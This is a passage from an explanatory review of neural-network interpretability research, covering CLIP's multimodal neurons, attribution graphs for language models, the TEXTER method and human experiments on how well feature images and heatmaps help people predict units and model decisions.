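All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. An agent trained on 100 levels can memorise them, and the one the researchers examined seemed to estimate the time remaining from irrelevant objects in the background. With many levels, memorising no longer works, so the network has to detect coins and buzzsaws wherever they appear. The researchers' diversity hypothesis is that readable features tend to form if and only if the training data vary enough.

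The trend is clear, but the ratings are unreliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other only 8.75%. The raters were not told the number of levels but could partly guess it from the displays, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is correct, some of GoogLeNet's channels may be readable partly because ImageNet is varied. The experiment can't establish this, because it varied only the number of levels in one game.

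### Neurons for pictures and words in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image half of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on pictures and text from the internet. They treated each channel as a neuron and described it with feature images, dataset examples and pictures of the English words that activated it most. One neuron responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

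A single feature image cannot show such a range, so Goh and colleagues steered the search towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. They maximised:

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) holds the activations of an earlier layer for image x, and f computes the neuron's activation from them. The weights w distinguish pictures of the theme from other pictures, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second bracket is activation times gradient, a form of attribution, so the search for a feature image favours aspects of the theme that also contribute to the neuron's activation.

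The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and 6% remained unclear. These are the researchers' own judgements, but a sample is better evidence about the layer than a collection of striking examples.

For a few neurons, the researchers also labelled hundreds of pictures across the range of activations, without seeing how strongly each picture activated the neuron. One neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names from part of Africa. At medium activations, which are much more common, it responded mostly to people of African descent. This matters for anyone looking for bias, because the strongest examples alone would not have shown what the neuron usually detects.

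Because many neurons responded to both objects and words, the team expected that writing on a picture could change its classification. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, describes a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. To measure how writing affected classification, the researchers wrote a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a linear classifier that used CLIP's features.

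| Text | Intended class | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Trying short class names | 62.2% |

By inspecting neurons, the researchers found texts that wouldn't appear in a list of class names, such as the dollar signs. But the weakness could be found without inspecting any neurons, and the word "shark" worked better than two of the three texts found through the neurons. The attacks also don't prove that the finance neuron caused the piggy bank classifications. Repeating the attacks with that neuron switched off would show how much of the effect passes through it.

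Goh and colleagues came closer to such a test with words for emotions. Attribution suggested that CLIP represents "bored" by combining a "relaxed" neuron with a "grumpy" one. For each combination they showed, the researchers gave the network a blank image, raised the activation of the leading neuron, and confirmed that the logit of the emotion word increased. The test covered only one neuron in each combination, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the researchers removed some neurons from the list by hand.

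One CLIP neuron responded both to words about terrorism and to words about Islam. OpenAI's researchers regarded this as a warning sign of bias, but did not measure whether the neuron changed any classification. The neurons didn't account for everything CLIP could do. It could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers reported finding no neuron, or simple combination of neurons, that represented the city.

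*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported similar neurons in language models trained only on text and then given images through an added component. Changing these neurons' activations could remove a concept from the model's caption. This is more direct evidence than the written attacks because the researchers changed the neurons themselves.

### Attribution graphs for language models

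In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the same combination to language models, which take text divided into tokens (words or parts of words) as input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method on a model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

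The units are features from a transcoder, and they resemble the directions of a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input, using only a few active features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that in a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later layer. The researchers replace the original blocks with the transcoder's predictions and trace the computation through this replacement model. For a particular prompt, they can add back the transcoder's errors to recover the blocks' original outputs.

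Text excerpts that strongly activate a feature replace feature images, and the links are attributions. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, computes the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error term on each later feature and on the logits. The user then groups features with similar meanings into supernodes, which makes the graph small enough to read. Supernodes serve the same purpose as the 2018 neuron groups, but the user forms them by reading the feature descriptions.

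If a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might lead from the token "Dallas" to several features that are active in texts about Texas. The user would merge these into one supernode, which would support the answer "Austin" together with another supernode for capitals. This explanation is a hypothesis about the original model until users test it. If it is correct, switching off the Texas features and activating features for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". *circuit-tracer* lets users run such tests by setting features to any value and running the model again.

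The graphs have suggested some less obvious mechanisms. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude chose the last word of a rhyming line before composing the words leading up to it. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlighted the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output.

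Later research has questioned whether the steps in a graph always match the steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small logical model that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of steps with separate single steps. In the Dallas example, the original model might derive "Texas" in one layer and "Austin" in the next. A single "Dallas" feature in the transcoder could produce both, because it can contribute to both layers. The transcoder's output would still be correct, and training would favour this solution because it needs one active feature instead of two. But the graph would connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and hide the role of "Texas".

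The study also found early signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes produced very different explanations of the same behaviour. A correct output from the replacement model is therefore not enough to confirm a graph, so researchers have to test the graph by changing the intermediate step in the original model.

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* aims to reduce the time people spend forming supernodes by having a language model group features based on their descriptions. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the groups included the intermediate step. By automated measures, the groups were as readable as those made by people. The capitals task is a favourable case because the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) brings the method back to images by training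 transcoders for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model that accepts both images and text.

### Turning the selected units into words

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, connected the parts into an automatic system for image classifiers, called TEXTER. It explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Integrated gradients select the six units that contributed most to the predicted class. The units can be the classifier's own or the directions of a sparse autoencoder.
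2. MACO generates one feature image that maximises the sum of the six activations.
3. A linear mapping converts the classifier's features for this image into CLIP's feature space, where pictures and texts can be compared.
4. The system compares the result with about 130 phrases for the class and returns the three closest. A language model writes 100 of the phrases from the name of the class, and a second model writes 30 after seeing the photograph.

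For one photograph of a cat sitting among cushions, TEXTER returned "whisker spots". Text-To-Concept, an older method that compares the features of the whole photograph with the phrases, returned "cushions".

Yamauchi and colleagues first checked whether the classifier assigned the feature image to the class it had predicted for the photograph. For a vision transformer, this happened for 11% of images made from its own units and 99% of those made from autoencoder directions. But using autoencoder directions lowered the share from 92% to 83% for ResNet-50, and from 79% to 48% for a version trained without labels. Even a high share is limited evidence, because the search deliberately activates units that support the class. The transformer's scores for all classes also differed considerably between the photographs and the feature images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44.

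The main comparison of the phrases is partly circular because it measures how well they match TEXTER's own feature images, and TEXTER selects its phrases for their similarity to those images. When the researchers compared the phrases with the original photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored higher on every classifier. They argue that this is expected, since a phrase can describe the photograph without describing the reason for the decision. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that TEXTER's phrases describe the reason.

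In a third test, the researchers changed the input. Another model marked the region of the photograph that each phrase described, and the researchers gradually inserted these regions into a blank image or deleted them from the photograph. They recorded the class's average score over these changes.

| Classifier | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
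| ResNet-50 | Random phrases | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |
| Vision transformer | Random phrases | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| Vision transformer | Text-To-Concept | 0.390 | 0.292 |
| Vision transformer | TEXTER | 0.405 | 0.270 |

TEXTER did best on all five classifiers, but the differences were small. Some of its advantage may come from choosing phrases about the right object. The photographs could contain several objects, and the list combined the phrases for every class the classifier had predicted, so random choice could return a phrase about a car when the class was "person". Choosing at random from only the phrases for "person" would have been a better comparison. Yamauchi and colleagues note that masking cannot separate two phrases that describe the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

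TEXTER can return only phrases on its list. If a classifier recognises a class by a watermark and neither language model mentions a watermark, the explanation will name something more plausible. The paper reports no user study and states that its text comparisons do not directly measure whether a phrase describes the evidence the classifier used.

### Which findings passed a test, and how researchers chose them

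The studies tested some of their explanations much more thoroughly than others.

| Explanation | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in the CoinRun agent detects buzzsaws | Removed the direction | Confirmed, but the network also detects buzzsaws in other ways |
| "Grumpy" and similar neurons contribute to words for emotions in CLIP | Raised the leading neuron's activation | Confirmed for that neuron |
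| A baseball supports "great white shark" in GoogLeNet | Pasted a baseball into photographs | Confirmed for the effect on the class |
| One GoogLeNet detector serves for both stitching and teeth | None that isolates the detector | Based on the feature image and its attributions |
| The CoinRun agent mistook a background shape for a coin | None reported | Based on the display |
| A CLIP neuron that links Islam with terrorism could bias decisions | None reported | A warning sign, according to the researchers |

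Even the confirmed cases don't show how often such displays lead to correct explanations, because the researchers chose which cases to publish. Carter et al. and Hilton et al. both describe examples in their articles as "cherry-picked". Selecting examples is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but readers also need to know how many other cases the researchers examined. If a team compared 200 pairs of classes and found a working patch for ten, its article could show three of those ten and leave out the 190 failures.

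The test on 1,000 photographs measures how reliably a chosen patch works, and the test on 10,000 levels measures how precisely an edit affects one chosen feature. Despite their size, neither test measures how often a new explanation from the same interface would be correct. To estimate that, researchers would have to pick classes or units at random, write down a prediction for each from the display, and report every result, including the cases where they could not draw a prediction from the display.

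## How well people can predict a unit from its explanation

In experiments on single units, researchers pick units, mostly at random, show people an explanation of each one and ask them to predict how it responds to new images. The share of correct predictions measures how well people understood the unit, if they couldn't have found the right answer some other way. Doshi-Velez and Kim described such forward-prediction tasks in 2017 as a general test for explanations.

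### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* was the first study to test people on a network's hidden units. Borowski and colleagues began with 45 channels of GoogLeNet, 36 drawn at random and nine chosen because they looked easy to interpret. For each channel, one side of the screen showed nine images that strongly excite it, and the other side showed nine that excite it least. Two new photographs appeared in between, one from each end of the channel's range, and the participant had to choose the one that strongly excites the channel. If the channel detects floppy ears, for example, one photograph might show a spaniel and the other a bridge.

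The reference images were feature images made with the 2017 method in some rounds and ImageNet photographs, which the researchers intended only as a simple baseline, in others. Without any reference images, participants stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment varied the number and kind of reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the main comparison online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* In the table, ± marks two standard errors.

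| Experiment | People | Correct with feature images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second laboratory experiment, same layout | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second laboratory experiment, one strong image and no weak ones | 23 | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online replication | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Feature images helped in every version, but photographs helped more. When people answered correctly in the first experiment, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and much more likely to be very confident. Across experiments with the full layout, results for feature images varied more than those for photographs, ranging from 65% to 82%, so the often-quoted 82% is the most favourable figure.

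Photographs had one advantage as explanations, because the participants were also tested on photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly need explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, which is a reasonable answer for a classifier of photographs. The feature images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Matching the activations would not have made the comparison fairer, because when the researchers stopped optimising the feature images at the photographs' level of activation, the images had little contrast and showed almost nothing meaningful.

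The second experiment included 10 experts and 13 lay people, and their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). Hand-picked channels weren't significantly easier than random ones with feature images (p = 0.18) or with photographs (p = 0.59). When Borowski and colleagues analysed both kinds of reference image together, the hand-picked channels had a small but significant advantage (p = 0.035). With so few participants, the experiments could have missed moderate differences. Still, most of the channels were random, so people's success doesn't depend on a few hand-picked ones.

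When asked how intuitive the feature images were as explanations of photographs, participants gave answers across the scale, with a neutral average. Some found the images exhausting to interpret. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain why they had.

The questions were deliberately easy, to find the best performance the images allow. Out of 50,000 photographs, the weak one came from the 20 that excited the channel least, and the strong one from ranks 91 to 110. The experiment therefore shows that people can often recognise what a channel's most extreme photographs have in common.

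### Covering part of a photograph

A participant can choose the right photograph for the wrong reason, because dataset examples don't separate things that usually appear together. Feature images are supposed to separate them, so a person who has learned from these images what causes the unit's response should be able to predict how hiding part of a photograph will change it.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 18 GoogLeNet channels to test how well people can predict a unit's response from its explanation. They took photographs that strongly excite a channel and made two copies of each, with a plain square covering about 16% of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. For example, if the channel detects ears and the photograph shows a spaniel on a sofa, one square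 might cover an ear and the other a cushion.

Five groups of 50 people worked online, four with different kinds of reference image and one with none. The group that saw feature images was right 68 ± 4% of the time. The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch scored between 66% and 67%. The group without reference images scored 60 ± 3% and was the only one that differed significantly from the others.

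People could beat chance without reference images because some parts of a photograph usually matter more than others. Without knowing anything about the channel, a person could be right 63% of the time either by choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered or by choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. People who saw the feature images did about five percentage points better than either rule.

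Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The task was hard partly because the two squares sometimes had similar effects, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference between those effects. A square of fixed size also can't cover an ear without covering something else. The study tested only 18 channels, so it could have missed a small advantage of feature images over photographs, but it doesn't support the claim that feature images are especially good at isolating causes.

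### Nine models and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer units, as one might expect because they have more channels to spare for each pattern. It applied the task with two photographs to nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, a small, old network with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the models had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The study covered about 84 random units from each model, with answers from 30 people per unit.

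With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. They scored no higher on any newer model than on GoogLeNet, and somewhat lower on the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it does not rule out a small benefit from scale.

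Photographs were more helpful than feature images in all seven models for which the researchers made feature images. They made none for the two vision transformers because they considered the available method hard to justify. Feature images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were clearly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This is consistent with the idea that adversarial patterns make feature images hard to read, but photographs were still more helpful for the robust network.

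In a further experiment with two of the models, the researchers made the questions harder by asking participants to judge less extreme photographs. They began with photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell close to chance when the explanations were feature images. It also fell sharply when the explanations were photographs, and fell further when participants had to judge photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people had found easy in the first version did not necessarily remain easy.

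Geirhos and colleagues' theorem allows this kind of failure, since a unit's extreme responses need not determine its other responses. The researchers checked whether the photographs that produced moderate activations belonged to a separate cluster, which would have made the harder questions unfair, but found one smooth distribution. A smooth distribution does not rule out a change of meaning like that of the CLIP neuron for parts of Africa, which responded to different things at medium and high activations. Displays such as the semantic dictionary show a channel's picture even when its activation is moderate, where the evidence that people can interpret the picture is weakest.

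Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 US dollars. They published their data so that others could develop an automatic measure. In their own first attempts, neither how concentrated a unit's activations were within an image nor how rarely the unit was active predicted how well people did.

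*Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents an automatic measure of how interpretable a unit is. According to Colin and colleagues, the measure replaces the human participant with a calculation of how similar two images look, and its results correlate with people's. Most of the differences it measured between models came from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes several other automatic measures, including one for how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is, and compares them with human judgements. Automatic measures can cover whole networks, but one that imitates people's answers can also reproduce the flaws of the task used to check it.

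### Right answers by elimination

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study reported rejecting the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images and choosing the other one. This shortcut also affected the comparison of neurons with learned directions. The study's test without reference images could not reveal the shortcut because it removed both the weakly and the strongly activating images.

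In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx, Serre and Oliver measured the effect of the shortcut by repeating the task for two of the nine models. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000). These images contain little or no information about what excites the unit, so participants who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%. Instead, participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 answers, 95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 answers, 51.3% to 55.9%).

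Since the shortcut helped more on one model than on the other, raw accuracies are not comparable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines gives:

83.0 − 60.0 = 23.0 points for ResNet-50

80.0 − 53.6 = 26.4 points for ViT-B/32

The transformer is now ahead by 3.4 points instead of behind by 3. But subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline. Suppose people understand a unit in a share u of the questions and answer the rest at the baseline rate b. Their accuracy is then u + (1 − u) · b, so:

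u = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| u, the share of questions understood | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this calculation, the two models are practically level, so the reversal depends on the choice of correction. The reversal is also small compared with the uncertainty. Sampling error in the two baselines alone gives the difference between them a margin of about 3 points either way, and the published accuracies add further error. The control experiment therefore weakens the evidence for the original order of the two models but doesn't firmly establish the opposite order.

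Photographs helped people more than feature images even when the shortcut was unavailable. In one version of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, people saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not answer by elimination. They scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with a feature image, both much lower than with the full set of references.

### Clicking and describing

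Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks in which people had no wrong answer to eliminate. They tested six vision transformers, two trained on labelled photographs and four foundation models, which are trained on much larger collections without such labels and are used as a basis for many applications. The units were sparse autoencoder directions from each model's last layer.

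For each direction, participants saw a display that combined a feature image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excite the direction, and nine heatmaps showing which parts of each photograph excite it. The heatmaps were made with RISE, which hides random parts of a photograph many times and records how the response changes.

They also selected the directions by attribution, as the 2018 channel view does. For each model, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes and used activation times gradient to find the three directions that contributed most to each prediction. Some directions were selected more than once, leaving between 545 and 1,305 different ones per model. The study therefore comes closer than the other experiments to testing an interface like those of 2018, although participants could not explore the display and answered questions about one direction at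 a time.

In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to respond. The researchers made a heatmap of that photograph too and scored the click against it. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share of pixels below the heatmap's average. The score is:

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

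Suppose 70% of the pixels have below-average activation, so m = 0.7. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 94% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A click on one with higher activation than only 35% scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.7 = 0.25. A click on a pixel with exactly average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

Random clicking would score slightly differently. A random click is equally likely to land on any percentile, so its average score is 0.75 − 0.5 · m, or 0.4 in the example. If a direction responds only in a small area, most pixels are below average, m is high and random clicks score even lower. In such cases, the scale slightly understates how much better people do than random clicks. The scores could also overstate how much the explanations help, because participants might do well by always clicking on the main object, as in the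 experiment with covered photographs. Colin and colleagues do not report what this rule would score.

In the second task, participants described the direction in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measured plausibility by using CLIP to compare each description with crops from the nine photographs; random pairs would score about 0.19. They measured agreement by using a language model to compare different people's descriptions of the same direction. The analysis of both tasks covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table lists the median for each model, with the click scores multiplied by 100.

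| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, small, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than each of the four foundation models, which are the same size, on all three measures of understanding. The foundation models' higher ability did not clearly explain the difference. Across the six models, none of the measures correlated significantly with accuracy at classifying photographs or dividing them into regions. But six models are too few to rule out a link, and some correlations were fairly strong, such as the rank correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance at dividing photographs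 into regions (p = 0.072).

People did better with models whose directions respond in small, well-defined areas. This property had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. Part of the connection could come from the measurements, because the researchers used the same RISE heatmaps to measure how concentrated each response was, score the clicks and choose the crops for plausibility. The agreement score does not use the heatmaps, and its correlation with this property was still 0.82. DINOv3, whose training is designed to encourage local features, outscored DINOv2 by almost nine points in the clicking task. This suggests that training could make models easier to understand, but the two models also differ in other ways.

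### Confidence and other limits

DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings of all six models and the lowest scores for clicking and agreement. Across the models, confidence was only weakly related to plausibility (rank correlation 0.34) and agreement (0.30). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found something similar within their models. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost all models with photographs, but for two models at most with feature images. A designer who asks users whether they understand a feature image may therefore learn little about whether they do.

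The study's main weakness is that it has to use a heatmap as the correct answer, because no one knows where a direction "really" responds. Participants had also learned from RISE heatmaps, so they may partly have learned to predict RISE. The study therefore scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from another method, HSIC. All scores fell, and ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP, but ViT-B remained first with 73.8. This check supports the comparison between models of the same size more than it supports the full ranking.

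Using CLIP to score the descriptions raises a similar problem, especially since CLIP is also one of the models under test. Six other scoring models all ranked ViT-B first and SigLIP last among the models of that size. But a description can closely match the photographs and still be wrong. "Bird on a branch" matches photographs of birds on branches very well, even if the direction responds only to the branch.

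All the directions came from last layers, so the results provide little evidence about the middle layers, which the 2018 displays mostly rely on. The experiment also didn't test the parts of the combined display separately, so participants might have done just as well with only the photographs and heatmaps. In an earlier comparison, Colin and colleagues found that learned directions were easier to recognise than neurons, so the scores for ordinary channels might be lower.

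### Designing a prediction test

Suppose a team has built a display for the channels of mixed4d and wants to know whether it helps people to predict them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as:

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

In the experiment with covered photographs, feature images raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, from 60% to 68%. The size of the gain depends on what people see in the condition without the explanation. For ResNet-50, the published 83% is 33 points above pure guessing but only 23 points above the result with uninformative images. The team should therefore run two baselines. One group receives no explanation, which shows how well people can predict using only common sense about photographs. Another sees a display of the same form with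 uninformative images, which reveals shortcuts in the task.

A third group should see only photographs that excite the channel, because a feature image is worth making only if it adds something to them. The team can also calculate how well simple rules, such as always choosing the main object, would score. If the task uses weakly activating images, choosing them from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories, makes it harder for people to answer by elimination. Leaving out the weakly activating images removes the problem.

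Testing a random sample of channels supports claims about the whole layer, while testing channels with high attribution supports claims about what users of the display will see. Hand-picked channels are suitable only for practice. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel calculated that detecting a ten-point difference between two models takes about 86 units from each, if the accuracy of single units has a standard deviation of 15 points. They settled for 84 units with 30 answers each, which requires 63 people to answer 40 questions each. With 30 answers, an accuracy of 80% for a single unit still has a standard error of about 7 points, so such a test is better for comparing models than for ranking channels.

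If money is short, testing more channels is better than collecting more answers for each. In a pilot study with 80 DINOv2 neurons, Colin and colleagues could estimate the overall score about twice as precisely from 30 neurons with all their data as from all 80 neurons with one image and three answers each.

The new photographs should cover the activations that occur in use. If a display shows channels with moderate activations, the team should include photographs well below the 99th percentile and report the results for each range separately. It should also fix its rules for excluding careless participants before collecting data. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel kept 76,000 of about 133,000 answers, and a team that discarded that many under rules chosen afterwards could shift the result considerably.

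The scores then support conclusions of different strength:

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on extreme photographs, with both baselines near 50% | People recognise what excites the unit most | How the unit responds to ordinary photographs |
| High accuracy on moderate photographs too | People can predict the unit across that range | Which part of the photograph causes the response |
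| Better prediction of the effect of covering parts than without an explanation | People have learned something about the cause | Whether feature images are needed for this |
| The same score with photographs alone | The rest of the display adds no measurable benefit | Whether it helps with another task |
| Accurate clicks | People know where the unit responds | Whether they can say what it responds to |
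| Descriptions that agree with one another | People interpret the display in the same way | Whether their interpretation is correct |
| High confidence | People find the display convincing | Whether they have understood the unit |

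## How well people can judge a model's decisions with these explanations

A person who can predict how a single unit responds may still misjudge the network's decision, because the decision depends on many units and on how later layers combine them. Most users want to predict the output for a new photograph, notice when a prediction is wrong, find out whether the network relies on something it should ignore, or decide how much to rely on the network. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and be useless for another. Most experiments on these tasks have tested heatmaps, and only a few have tested concepts, example images or feature images.

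### Predicting the output for a new photograph

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers. Six showed correct detections, three showed animals the network had missed and three showed false detections. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap for each example, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they had to judge.

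People who saw heatmaps correctly predicted the network's output 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, rightly or wrongly, so a person who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants did not know this proportion, and it does not affect the comparison between the groups, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network's mistakes. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false ones and 36.7% of the misses.

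The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of those named by people with heatmaps were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or outlines, compared with 54.6% for people without heatmaps. People with heatmaps mentioned colour and background less often, although a network may depend on either. A heatmap cannot easily show a property of the whole picture, such as contrast.

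*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated this kind of test in three situations with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones without any explanation. One group saw no heatmaps while studying the photographs. Another saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching areas without using the network, to check whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention. Six other groups each saw heatmaps from one attribution method. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

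| Photographs | No heatmap | Uninformative heatmap | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (gradient) |

For the huskies and wolves, the researchers trained GoogLeNet, the network used in the 2018 displays, on biased photographs so that it relied on the background. Half of the photographs shown to participants were ones it had misclassified, so knowing the animals did not help. Such a bias is easy to see when a heatmap marks the snow instead of the wolf, and Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy by 21 percentage points. The leaves tested whether lay people could learn an unfamiliar strategy from a network, and three of the six methods helped significantly. None of the methods helped with the foxes, which an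 ordinary ResNet50 often confused.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when two classes differ in the same places. If the network tells two foxes apart by their ears, a heatmap marks the ears on both but does not show which shape counts for which fox. In their data, the methods were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. The data covered only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Feature images could show the shape, but the experiment did not include any.

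The researchers also compared usefulness with a standard technical score, which measures how fast the class score falls when one deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest. Some of the methods with the best technical scores were among the least useful to people. Technical accuracy is still necessary, since a misleading heatmap can help only by luck, but designers can't predict from it what users will learn.

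### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Checking a prediction is a different task, because the user already sees the label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs, each with the label that ResNet-34 had chosen and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heatmap from an attribution method, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest to the new one in a late layer of the network.

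| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap, even though only two of them described the classifier. People did significantly better with the nearest photographs than with Grad-CAM. The photographs could show, for example, that real lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in question lacks. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with the nearest photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with the label and confidence alone. Few lay people can tell similar breeds apart, so a photograph of a similar dog seems to confirm the label.

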